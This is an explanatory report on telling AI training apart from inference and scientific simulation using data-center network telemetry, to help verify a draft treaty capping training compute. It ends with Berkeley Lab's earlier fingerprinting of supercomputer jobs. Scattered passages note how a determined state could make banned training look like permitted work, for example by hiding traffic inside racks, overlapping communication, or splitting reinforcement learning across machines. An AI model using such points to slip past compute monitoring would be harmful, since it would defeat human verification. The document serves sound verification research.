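# Classifying training, inference and scientific computing workloads from data-center network telemetry

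## What a treaty monitor asks and what the network shows

Workload classification means working out what kind of task a computer is running from outside measurements, without reading the program or its data. In an AI data center, some of these measurements can come from the network that connects the machines. A large job runs on hundreds or thousands of chips that have to exchange partial results, and every exchange leaves a trace showing how many bytes were sent, from which machine to which, and when. Data center operators already collect these traces to keep their services running properly. Over the past few years, AI governance researchers have asked whether an outside inspector could use the same data to check that a country is complying with an AI agreement.

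The chips are accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which are built for heavy parallel arithmetic. Training repeatedly adjusts an AI model's numerical weights until the model performs well. Inference runs a finished model to answer a request. Accelerators also run scientific simulations, such as climate models, that may have nothing to do with AI. An inspector can learn little about which of these is happening by counting chips, because the hardware is often the same. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center with 83,000 GPUs that can run either training or inference jobs.

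### The rule and its thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty, which shows what an inspector would have to check. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward AI far smarter than humans. No government has adopted it, and the drafters say the political will does not yet exist.

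The draft measures a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, and bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require advance reporting, approval and monitoring, while smaller runs have no such requirements. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of an existing model. "Training" includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as a model's first training. Inference on existing models stays legal, and the treaty's technical body could exempt activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the ceiling.

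These limits are low. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The best-known American threshold was far higher. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that both regimes relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

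Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Governing Through the Cloud* that reaching the American line would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators for 90 days. For the treaty's much lower ceiling, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in under twelve days. A banned run could therefore occupy a small part of a modern data center for less than two weeks, and an inspector who looked only for jobs that fill a building would miss it.

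Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must sit in a declared facility. There the verifier, the party checking compliance, may use inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and networking, and reruns of declared work. If these methods don't give enough assurance, the prover, whose data center is under inspection, must switch the hardware off. The main reason to want a good classifier is to avoid that shutdown. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and describes methods of verifying chip activity as a way to make complete shutdown unnecessary. Four of the eight include monitoring by devices outside the chip, and five include limits on bandwidth or latency. All of this concerns data centers the verifier already knows about, and internal traffic records don't help find hidden ones.

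### Kind, size and extent

A treaty monitor who asks "Is this a banned training run?" is asking several questions, and a method can work well for one of them but be useless for another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates them into workload classification (what kind of job is this?), compute accounting (how large is it?) and cluster configuration (which machines belong to it?). A job here means one program running across a set of accelerators.

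Heim and colleagues classify workloads by kind. They first separate AI from graphics and scientific computing, then divide AI work into design, training, enhancement and deployment. The treaty's boundary does not match these stages exactly. Reinforcement learning counts as training, but much of its computing goes into generating text, the same operation as serving a user.

Size follows from a simple product. If N accelerators, each with a peak speed of P operations per second, run at an average utilization u for t seconds, the job performs about

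C = N × P × u × t

operations. The hardware's data sheet supplies P. Traffic records can suggest N and t, but they give u only indirectly, so a verifier must assume a value or measure it some other way. Heim and colleagues add that a customer's total computing is an upper bound on any single job, whatever its kind, so a monitor can set aside everyone whose total falls below the line. That filter was strong at 10^26, which few customers could reach. At 10^24 it removes far fewer.

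The formula also shows why the verifier needs the cluster extent, meaning the set of accelerators that belong to one job. A verifier who mistook the run on 1,000 H100s for ten jobs of 100 accelerators each would count 10^23 operations per job and classify one banned run as ten that only need approval. The opposite mistake, treating unrelated small jobs as one, would produce a false violation.

### The links in an AI data center

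The basic unit is the node, a single server that typically holds four to eight accelerators, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Accelerators within a node exchange data over a short, very fast connection, such as Nvidia's NVLink. Data going to other nodes' accelerators passes through network cards and switches, which engineers call the back end or compute network. Storage, which holds training data and saved copies of models, usually has its own connection. *DualPath* (2026) describes a standard Nvidia design in which each of a node's eight accelerators has a 400-gigabit-per-second card for the compute network, and the node has a separate card for storage. The design isolates the two networks so that reading a large dataset does not slow the exchanges between accelerators. Other links connect to the outside world and carry users' requests and the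 model's answers.

Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's data center has a back-end network with 800 gigabits per second for each accelerator and a front-end network, for general connectivity, with 200. The back end has three levels of switches: one at the racks, a middle layer, and a "spine" that connects everything. Above the rack switches, the network spreads packets over many paths, so a higher switch may carry only fragments of a given transfer. O'Gara and colleagues note that a network card or switch receives information only about the devices directly connected to it. A verifier therefore has to combine records from many switches to see traffic across the whole network.

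Even the combined records miss traffic between accelerators in the same node or, in newer designs, the same rack. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that this traffic bypasses the network fabric entirely because it travels over NVLink. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a current Nvidia rack, the GB300 NVL72, in which 72 accelerators share one NVLink domain at up to 1.8 terabytes per second each. Meta's back end, at 0.1 terabytes per second, is roughly an order of magnitude slower. Meta also groups its accelerators into NVLink domains of 72, about 1,150 in all, and a back-end monitor cannot record the traffic inside them.

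A single island can do enough computing to pass the treaty's ceiling. The GB300 rack is rated at 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and at half that rate it would pass the ceiling in about 64 days. Such ratings often assume a shortcut that training seldom uses, so the real figure may be closer to four months. Because the job would fit inside one rack in either case, evidence about the rack's use would have to come from somewhere other than the back-end switches. The treaty's hardware count would still cover the rack, since Scher and colleagues list its predecessor among the clusters that must sit in monitored facilities.

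### From flow records to a communication graph

Network telemetry measures traffic without recording its content. Its usual unit is the flow record, a log entry that lists one transfer's source, destination, start time, duration and size. Adding up the records for a period produces a flow matrix, a table of how many bytes each machine sent to each other machine. The matrix can be drawn as a communication graph, with machines as points and transfers as lines.

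Suppose that in one minute nodes A and B exchange 40 gigabytes, nodes C and D exchange 5 gigabytes, and nothing passes between the pairs. The graph then has two disconnected parts, and a verifier would guess that there are two jobs. Real graphs are harder to interpret, because shared storage can connect otherwise unrelated machines, and separate copies of one deployed model may never communicate. The matrix also omits timing within the period, so a verifier who needs to see the rhythm of the traffic has to go back to the flow records.

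The shape of the graph depends on how engineers have divided the work. In data parallelism, several copies of a model process different data. In each training step, the copies compute on one batch of data, add together their gradients, which are the calculated corrections to the weights, and then update the weights. An exchange like this among a whole group of accelerators is called a collective communication. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers of the model to different accelerators, each of which passes its results to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within a single layer. It requires such frequent exchanges that engineers usually keep it on NVLink, where the back-end switches do not record it. Expert parallelism spreads a model's specialist sub-networks over many accelerators and sends each piece of text to a few of those sub-networks, so many machines exchange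 data with many others.

Inference on a large model can also use pipeline, tensor and expert parallelism, but it computes no gradients and so has no gradient sum. Traffic that repeats at regular intervals does not prove training either. A climate model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and after each time step every block sends its boundary values to its neighbors. This halo exchange can be as regular as the traffic from training steps.

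### Scoring a classifier

A classifier can miss a restricted training run or flag a permitted job, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. The table below sorts 100 hypothetical jobs, 20 of which are restricted training runs.

| | Flagged as training | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted training run | 18 | 2 |
| Permitted workload | 4 | 76 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real training runs that the classifier flags (18 of 20, or 90 percent). The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted workloads that it wrongly flags (4 of 80, or 5 percent). Its accuracy is 94 percent, but a classifier that never flagged anything would still be 80 percent accurate. The base rate is the share of all monitored jobs that are violations, here 20 percent. It would presumably be far lower under a working treaty, and a larger share of flags would then be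 mistakes.

### How the governance literature posed the problem

Heim and colleagues were the first to examine the idea at length, in 2024, with cloud companies doing the classifying. A provider would list the hardware configurations capable of frontier training, collect labeled examples of jobs on each, set thresholds or train a classifier, and then compare the result with what the customer had declared. A person would follow up on doubtful cases. They expected frontier training to be recognizable by its tens of thousands of accelerators, fairly constant utilization, communication patterns within and between nodes, and limited internet traffic. In six interviews, commercial providers told them that companies often collect such data already. They judged that classifying large training and inference jobs was "likely feasible", but warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when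 a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Monitoring is easier when an independent cloud company runs the data center, because the company owns the switches that produce the records and has little reason to help a customer cheat. Under a treaty, the operator may itself be the suspect or may answer to a government under suspicion.

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) ask whether anyone can reliably classify workloads as training, inference or non-AI computing, and whether a monitor can detect large training runs while preserving developers' privacy. One open problem they list is building a classifier from the high-level data that providers already hold and keeping it reliable as hardware, software and algorithms change. The other is making it robust against customers who try to game it.

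Reading the prover's code would settle many doubtful cases, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that this code could be among a government's most sensitive secrets when international tensions are high. They would prefer to classify workloads from measures such as power draw and the bandwidth within and between servers, but they expect that a well-resourced state could fool many of these measures. One remedy they suggest is to give an inspector temporary access to the code to confirm that the chips are running approved inference. The inspector records the measurements at that time and afterward checks only that they stay close to that baseline. Another remedy is to cap the bandwidth between small groups of chips so that they can still run inference but not a large training run. The cap relies on the fact that training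 with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth than inference.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes collecting more data. Network taps would intercept the content that accelerators exchange, and trusted equipment would confidentially compare it with what the prover had declared. Content can support much finer checks than byte counts can, but both sides must trust the devices, and the paper lists the analysis of tapped data as an unsolved research problem.

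*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that many proposals for regulation implicitly rely on someone being able to identify training. *The Closing Window* (2026) says the ideal is to distinguish training from inference "without being overly invasive", while letting small or narrow training runs continue. Ansari's engineering review (April 2026) rates workload classification as deployable today only where the operator cooperates. The review adds that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate or molecular simulation, so a verifier needs a second signal.

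## The traffic of training, serving and simulation, with numbers

To use network telemetry as that second signal, a verifier has to know what traffic each kind of job should produce. The four features that matter are how many bytes move, when the bursts come, what shape the flow matrix has, and which links carry the load. A verifier can make usable estimates of these from a model's published dimensions, and several groups have measured them on working clusters.

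In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) start from two payloads, activations and gradients. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a row of numbers, called activations, that passes from layer to layer. For a batch of B sequences of T tokens, with d numbers per row and s bytes per number, the activations between two layers fill B × T × d × s bytes. A model with P weights has one gradient per weight, so its gradients fill P × s bytes. Avesani and colleagues point out that these sizes are not yet network traffic, which also depends on how engineers divide the model, which algorithm carries out each exchange, and whether the accelerators involved sit in the same node.

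### One training step

In plain data parallelism, each worker is an accelerator with its own copy of the model. It runs its share of the batch forward through the layers, compares the predictions with the real next tokens, and works backward through the layers to calculate the gradients. The workers then sum their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, which leaves the same total on every worker.

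A common way to do the sum is to arrange the N workers in a ring. Each worker cuts its gradients, G bytes in all, into N equal pieces. In every round it sends one piece of G/N bytes to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes the result on. After N − 1 rounds, each worker holds the finished sum for one piece. Another N − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces around the ring. Each worker has then sent

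V = 2(N − 1)/N × G

bytes. With two workers this equals G, and with many workers it approaches 2G. The volume per worker therefore hardly changes between a job on 100 machines and a job on 10,000. A verifier cannot read the size of a job from the traffic of one machine and has to find the cluster extent from the communication graph.

Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so engineers combine data parallelism with other kinds, such as tensor and pipeline parallelism. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for each part of the traffic and compares them with real training runs of models with up to 145 billion parameters. One test model has 39 billion parameters and ran on 64 accelerators, with two pipeline stages, tensor groups of eight and four data-parallel copies. If each step processes 1,536 sequences of 2,048 tokens,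 the largest batch the paper lists for this model, then by the formulas one accelerator sends about 3.2 terabytes per step for tensor parallelism, 13 gigabytes for pipeline parallelism and 7 gigabytes for the gradient sum.

Tensor parallelism also made up more than 99 percent of the volume in their measurements. *Networking for LLM training*, a reference page, gives its share as 75 percent or more. If each tensor group fits inside a node, as it does in the example, nearly all of this traffic stays on NVLink. The back-end switches carry about 20 gigabytes per accelerator per step, or 0.6 percent of the total. The gradient sum, the one exchange that inference never needs, accounts for about a third of those 20 gigabytes.

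### A model with 671 billion parameters

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) give the best-known estimate of the gap between training and inference traffic in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, where they study whether a bandwidth cap could block training but allow inference. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradients take up 1.342 terabytes. They assume that a node sends and receives this amount once per 10-second step. That averages about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second in both directions combined, which they round down to 10^11.

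A node with eight accelerators never holds all the gradients of such a model, so the assumption about what one node sends needs checking. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company trained the model on which R1 is built, using 2,048 accelerators in 256 nodes, with 16 pipeline stages and 64-way expert parallelism. One copy of the specialist sub-networks, or experts, which contain nearly all the weights, is therefore spread over 16 × 64 = 1,024 accelerators. Each node holds 1/128 of that copy, with about 10.5 gigabytes of gradients. There are two such copies, so the ring formula's factor is 1 and the node sends 10.5 gigabytes per step. DeepSeek's pipeline schedule also keeps a second set of parameters, and the cluster holds more copies of the other layers. These might raise the figure to 30 or 40 gigabytes, still a few percent of 1.342 terabytes.

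The 10-second step is more realistic. DeepSeek's batches grew to 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or 63 million tokens per step. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, reports that training takes about 250 billion operations per token. If each accelerator sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible rate for this hardware, a step would take about 19 seconds. Traffic from the gradient sum would then average between 0.5 and 2 gigabytes per second per node, about a hundredth of the published estimate.

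Yet the total traffic of a node in this run probably did come near 10^11 bytes per second, for a different reason. At each of the 58 layers that contain experts, the model picks 8 of 256 experts for every token. The accelerator that holds the token sends its activations to the chosen experts, and they send their results back. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four nodes, so that one copy per node would do. The activations have 7,168 values, which travel out at one byte each and back at two. The backward pass repeats the exchange with gradients of the activations. One token can thus cause

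7,168 × 3 bytes × 4 nodes × 58 layers × 2 passes ≈ 10 MB

of traffic between nodes. Each node's share of the batch is about 246,000 tokens, which makes up to 2.5 terabytes per step, or more than 120 gigabytes per second.

The estimate by Sarbakysh and Moskvin does fit a different layout, in which each pod trains a whole copy of the model. A pod here means a larger group of accelerators on one fast internal network, such as the 72 in an NVL72 rack. Each pod would send 1.34 to 2.7 terabytes of gradients per step, depending on how many pods take part. At 10 seconds per step, this is 134 to 270 gigabytes per second. A bandwidth cap designed around the gradient sum therefore makes most sense at the edge of a pod that can hold the whole model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name LoRA fine-tuning as an exception they did not analyze. LoRA trains only a small fraction of the weights, so the gradients shrink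 in proportion. Training methods designed for slow connections also reduce the volume.

### The rhythm of a training run

Training alternates between computing and exchanging data, so its traffic starts and stops. Li and colleagues recorded what one accelerator sent during a step of their 145-billion-parameter run and found blocks of traffic at regular intervals. Each batch passes through the pipeline in small portions, and each portion produces one block on the forward pass and another on the backward pass. The traffic from summing gradients comes at the end of the step. Most of the recorded traffic was tensor-parallel, so a monitor on the back-end switches would record sparser traffic, with pipeline transfers followed by one larger burst.

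The step-to-step rhythm of training persists at very large scale. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) examined a Meta training run on more than 64,000 accelerators. The median step took 18.8 seconds, and 90 percent of the measured step times fell between 18.6 and 19.3 seconds. Communication within the step was less steady, with an all-reduce taking 3.0 seconds at the median but 5.7 seconds at the 95th percentile. The standard deviation of communication times was nearly three times that of a run on 16,000 accelerators. *Holmes*, which describes a system for diagnosing slow training, reports that some steps on clusters of tens of thousands of accelerators took more than twice the normal time. A classifier therefore has to tolerate some irregularity to detect real training runs, but too much tolerance would make it mistake many other workloads for training.

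Developers can also make the pauses between bursts less distinct by overlapping communication with computation. They have a strong reason to do so, since communication took up to 55 percent of the step time in the production jobs that Li and colleagues examined. DeepSeek's schedule processes two portions of a batch together, so that one computes while the other communicates. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this can completely hide both expert and pipeline communication behind computation. The traffic still crosses the network, but it may look more like a continuous stream than a series of bursts.

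The monitor's recording interval also limits what a verifier can detect. A flow matrix that totals traffic by the minute would merge about three of Meta's 19-second steps into one entry. A verifier needs records at intervals well below a step's length to detect the repeating pattern, and probably at millisecond intervals to detect the smaller blocks within each step.

### The shape of the matrix

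*TOPOOPT* (Wang, Khazraee and colleagues, 2022) was the first large published study of this traffic in production. It used traces from hundreds of training jobs at Meta to help build networks whose connections match the traffic. Most of the jobs used between 32 and 700 accelerators and lasted more than 10 hours. The paper shows the flow matrices of four jobs as heatmaps, with color indicating the bytes sent between each pair of nodes. All four have a diagonal band, which indicates a ring in which each node sends to the next. Other patches differ from model to model, depending on how engineers divided the work. Each job's heatmap was identical at every training step, though the pattern changed within each step as the job moved from the forward pass to the backward pass and the gradient sum.

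These jobs predate the boom in large language models, and some of Meta's training was for recommendation systems, which predict what a user will want to see. Wang and colleagues calculated the traffic of one such model divided in two ways across 16 nodes. Plain data parallelism required 44-gigabyte transfers in a ring. When they placed the model's four large lookup tables on four separate nodes, the largest transfer fell to 4 gigabytes, and new lines appeared in the traffic matrix between those four nodes and all the others. The same model can therefore have very different matrices depending on how it is divided. A repeated ring is evidence of training in general, including many small, permitted jobs.

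Li and colleagues showed that the same regularity holds for dense language models, whose layers all process every token. The pipeline, tensor and data-parallel settings determine which accelerators exchange data, and the model's dimensions determine how much, so engineers can compute both before the job starts. In the resulting matrix of traffic between accelerators, tensor and data-parallel groups appear as small blocks or rings, and the pipeline adds two diagonal lines, one for activations traveling forward and one for gradients returning. According to *Networking for LLM training*, 99 percent of processor pairs never communicate when engineers combine these three kinds of parallelism, so the matrix is mostly empty.

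Mixture-of-experts models fill in more of the traffic matrix and make it less predictable, because the choice of experts depends on the text, but some order remains. Li and colleagues found that each expert layer produced four exchanges per batch, two forward and two backward, during the training of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The second exchange reverses the first, because each token's result returns to where the token came from. The backward pass repeats both patterns, because the gradients pass through the same experts. The traffic also became more even over the first 500 steps, as the model learned to spread tokens across its experts.

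The repetition in the backward pass could in principle help a verifier distinguish training from inference, which has no backward pass. But Li and colleagues measured only training, on a small model. The verifier would also need separate records for each exchange to detect the repetition, because a matrix summed over a minute shows only that many accelerators sent similar amounts to many others.

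### Serving a model

For inference, Sarbakysh and Moskvin count only the text that enters and leaves a pod. They take 10,000 tokens per second for each accelerator as a generous figure for the 671-billion-parameter model and allow two bytes per token. A pod of 72 accelerators then exchanges

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB

per second with the outside. Their training estimate is nearly 100,000 times as large. The gap arises because only the copies of a model in training have gradients to share.

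Inside the pod, the same service moves an enormous amount of data. If each of a token's eight experts sits on a different accelerator from the token itself, the token causes

7,168 values × 3 bytes × 8 experts × 58 layers ≈ 10 MB

of traffic. The dimensions agree with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which gives the model 61 layers, all but the first three with experts. Zhao and colleagues use a similar formula but count nine experts, because every token also visits one shared expert. This would raise the figure to about 11 megabytes, unless every accelerator keeps its own copy of the shared expert. At 10,000 tokens per second, each accelerator would send about 100 gigabytes per second. The pod's internal network would carry some 7 terabytes per second, five million times as much as the text that crosses its edge.

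Whether a verifier's monitor records this traffic depends on the hardware. In an NVL72 rack the traffic stays on NVLink, but DeepSeek's service ran on nodes of eight accelerators. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes units of 32 accelerators on 4 nodes for reading prompts and units of 320 on 40 nodes for generating answers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes another DeepSeek layout, with 144 accelerators on 18 nodes for generation. In a unit of 320, about 97 percent of the accelerators are outside any given node, so nearly all of the 10 megabytes per token passes through the back-end switches. At a modest 1,000 tokens per second for each accelerator, an eight-accelerator node would send about 80 gigabytes per second, close to the 120 gigabytes per second for training the same model.

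The network can even limit how fast such a service runs. Zhao and colleagues consider an accelerator with a 50-gigabyte-per-second network card that handles 32 tokens at a time. Sending the activations out and back for one layer takes 121 microseconds. With two groups of tokens alternating through all 61 layers, each new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds. In this ideal case the card is always busy, so a monitor that measures only traffic volume could not distinguish the service from heavy training.

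Tensor parallelism can also span nodes. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyzes a newer DeepSeek model on two nodes with eight accelerators each, and one of its configurations splits every layer across all 16. This puts traffic that engineers normally keep on NVLink onto the back-end network, even though the job is a small inference service.

The difference in traffic volume between training and inference thus depends on where the monitor is placed. The volumes may differ by a factor of 100,000 at the edge of a pod that holds an entire model, but hardly at all at the edge of an eight-accelerator node.

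### Cached context

Traffic crossing the edge of a pod may include not only text but also the key-value cache. This cache holds intermediate results for every token of a prompt, so that the model need not compute them again for each new word of the answer. Zhao and colleagues give its size as 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. A 10,000-token prompt that takes 20 kilobytes to send as text therefore produces 700 megabytes of cache in DeepSeek-V3 and 5.2 gigabytes in Llama.

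When different machines read prompts and write answers, the cache has to be sent between them. DeepSeek separates the two stages because reading keeps the processors busy, while writing mostly waits for memory. If a 72-accelerator pod only read prompts, at the same 10,000 tokens per second per accelerator, and sent every cache to another pod, it would send 50 gigabytes per second. That is about half of the 100 gigabytes per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assign to training. They note that their experiments did not account for this kind of caching. A prover could avoid this traffic between pods by keeping both stages in one pod, though it would lose some efficiency. A treaty with bandwidth caps might have to require this, and the parties would have to decide that before choosing the cap.

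Cache transfers are recognizable because they run in one direction, from the machines that process prompts to the machines that generate output, and their size follows the length of the prompts. A gradient sum sends equal amounts of data around a closed group of machines. Loading a model onto its accelerators is also a one-way transfer, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin observe, and it normally happens once at the start. Loading DeepSeek-V3 would move 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, enough to exceed a simple limit on volume.

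Regular timing alone does not distinguish training from serving. Traffic from a lightly used service follows the arrival of users' requests, but a busy service generates tokens for many users together in regular steps, so its traffic also has a repeating pattern. *Think Before You Grid-Search* calculates a minimum of 20 to 32 milliseconds per step for its two-node example, hundreds of times shorter than the 19-second steps of Meta's large training run. Training also has fast exchanges within each step, so a verifier would look for the slower repeating pattern of the gradient sum on top of them.

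Routes within the network also differ slightly. In training, DeepSeek sends each token across the back end to the accelerator in the destination node that has the same position as the sender, and NVLink then carries it to the accelerator that holds the expert. When the service generates answers, it sends tokens directly to the expert's accelerator. A monitor that identifies individual network cards could perhaps detect the difference. But the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that the machines that read prompts use the same routing method as training, so this clue would not distinguish them from training.

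Front-end traffic, which runs outside the back-end network, is another clue. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025), an expired working draft for an Internet standards body, observes that training can stay entirely inside one data center, whereas a service for the public has to use the Internet. Steady front-end traffic in proportion to back-end traffic would support a prover's claim to be serving customers. The absence of such traffic would prove little, since a company may run large batches of inference for its own purposes.

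### Scientific simulation

In a grid simulation such as a climate model, the size of the halo exchange follows from the surface of each accelerator's block. Take a cube with 256 cells on each side, 10 variables per cell (such as pressure, temperature and wind speeds) and 8 bytes per variable. The cube has six faces of 65,536 cells, so in each time step the accelerator sends

6 × 256² × 10 × 8 bytes ≈ 31.5 MB.

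At 20 steps per second, the halo exchange comes to about 630 megabytes per second for each accelerator. If a node holds eight of these cubes, stacked two by two by two, half of the faces lie inside the node. The other half produce about 2.5 gigabytes per second of traffic to other nodes, slightly more than the estimated gradient traffic per node in DeepSeek's training run.

Simulation traffic rates vary widely with the design of the simulation. The computation for a cubic block of cells grows with its volume, but the traffic grows only with its surface area, so larger blocks communicate less per calculation. Some methods need values from two or more layers of cells in neighboring blocks, which multiplies the traffic. There is no natural gap between the traffic rates of simulation and gradient sums.

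The shape of the matrix is more distinctive. Each block exchanges data with the same six neighbors throughout the run, so the communication graph is a three-dimensional grid, whereas a training pipeline is closer to a chain. Simulations also contain exchanges that resemble those of training. In *StressBench*, Chester, Groves and colleagues traced four small programs that stand in for larger scientific codes and rebuilt their traffic from standard parts. A program that calculates heat flow performs two all-reduces and one halo exchange in each round of its solver. An all-reduce in such a solver typically adds up one number from each machine, so it moves a few bytes, whereas one in training moves gigabytes. A classifier given only the type of operation could confuse the two, but one that also has transfer sizes should not.

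Other simulations need every machine to exchange data with every other, such as molecular dynamics, which follows the motion of individual atoms. Electric forces act over long distances, and adding them up pair by pair would take far too long. Programs instead spread the charges onto a grid, apply a Fourier transform, which turns the sum into a multiplication, and then transform the result back. A three-dimensional transform works along one direction at a time. When it changes direction, the data each accelerator needs is spread across all the others, so they have to redistribute the grid among themselves. Chester and colleagues traced the same kind of redistribution in a program taken from a cosmology code.

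Suppose 64 accelerators share a three-dimensional grid with 512 points on each side and 16 bytes per point. Each accelerator holds 33.6 megabytes and sends almost all of it to the others in each redistribution. Each time step needs one redistribution for the Fourier transform and one for its inverse, so at 50 time steps per second, each accelerator sends about 3.3 gigabytes per second. In the flow matrix, this all-to-all exchange looks much like expert parallelism. The Fourier transform sends blocks of equal size every time, while the traffic among experts varies with the text, but this difference may be small because developers train their models to use all experts evenly.

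The table below expresses each estimate as the traffic leaving one node with eight accelerators, so that the estimates can be compared. The serving rows assume 1,000 tokens per second per accelerator.

| Workload | Exchange | Sent by one node |
|---|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | Gradient sum | 0.5–2 GB/s |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | Activations to and from experts | up to 120 GB/s |
| Serving DeepSeek-V3 across many nodes | Activations to and from experts | 80 GB/s |
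| Reading prompts for DeepSeek-V3 | Cached context | 0.6 GB/s |
| Serving from within a single node or pod | Text only | 16 KB/s |
| Grid simulation | Halo exchange | 2.5 GB/s |
| Molecular dynamics | Fourier transform | 23 GB/s |

No volume threshold sorts these rows correctly. A limit of 1 gigabyte per second would block both simulations and the service that spans many nodes. A limit of 100 gigabytes per second would allow all three, but it would also allow dense-model training, which has no expert traffic and may send only a few gigabytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that they did not test weather simulation or other non-AI uses of accelerators. A verifier who must permit scientific computing needs either the timing and the matrix as well as the volume, or separate limits for declared scientific clusters.

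Simulation and training also produce similar file traffic. Simulations periodically save their state or write out images, and Chester and colleagues include these bursts in their reconstructions, with many machines sending to a few storage nodes. Training runs save copies of the model in much the same way. Where storage has its own network, these transfers do not reach the back-end monitor.

### Reinforcement learning

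The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that it combines a large amount of inference with a small amount of conventional training. The model first writes many answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer then updates the weights to make good answers more likely. Zhao and colleagues describe generation speed as a critical bottleneck in this cycle. A monitor that watches during generation would record traffic like that of an ordinary inference service. If separate machines do the generating, most of the job's accelerators may never take part in a gradient sum. The generating machines still need the new weights after every update or every few updates, and for a model like DeepSeek-V3 each full copy is 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Repeated one-way transfers of this size from a small training group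 to a large generating group would be unusual for a public service, which loads a model once and keeps it for weeks. To find these transfers, a verifier would have to observe several cycles and recognize both groups as one job. A rule that classified each machine separately would label most of the machines as permitted inference.

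## Berkeley Lab: recognizing scientific codes from their messages

Security researchers tried to identify programs from their messages long before anyone proposed checking an AI treaty that way. The first sustained attempt began around 2010 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Scientists state a purpose when they apply for time on a shared supercomputer, but the operator rarely knows what they then run. In *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, Peisert (2010) asked how an operator could check whether a job matches its stated purpose. The user might be working on something else, or an intruder might have stolen the user's login. In *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012) point to a growing black market for computing power, with websites that offered to crack a password in 20 minutes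 for $17. The program's name is weak evidence of what is running, because anyone can rename a file.

The operator's task resembles that of a verifier checking a prover's declaration, except that the operator owns the supercomputer and can install monitoring software on it.

### The message logs

Most scientific programs of the time exchanged data through the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard set of commands for sending messages between the processes of a parallel program. The Berkeley researchers used Integrated Performance Monitoring (IPM), a tool that intercepts each MPI call. Each log entry lists the call type, the message size, the partner process and the number of times the call was made. For example, an entry might show that a process made 26 calls, each sending 599,136 bytes to process 1.

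IPM adds identical calls together, so the logs do not preserve their order. Recording the order would have slowed the production machines too much. The logs are therefore closer to a flow matrix than to a list of flow records, but they also include the names of the calls, which a switch does not record. Peisert considered monitoring the network itself but judged that doing so in real time without slowing the machine would be extremely difficult or impossible.

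Peisert's own small experiment used twelve programs or variants of programs, trained the classifiers mostly on runs with 64 processors, and tested them on runs with 256. Classifying each processor separately gave poor results, and none of the four methods correctly classified any processor running Cactus, a simulator of general relativity. With one set of summary statistics per run, two of the methods identified eight of nine test runs, although three of the nine came from the same fusion program. Peisert's explanation was that process 0 usually coordinates the others, which behave much alike, so including data from every processor gives too much weight to their repetitive behavior. The training data had no example of another test program, Hypre, so the classifiers could not identify it. Peisert called the work preliminary and wrote that validating it would take tens or even hundreds of sets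 of logs.

Two larger studies followed. *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns* (Whalen, Engle and colleagues, 2012) used 328 logs, totaling 34 gigabytes, from 19 programs. Whalen, Peisert and Bishop used 1,681 logs from 29 programs, some of which ran on thousands of processes.

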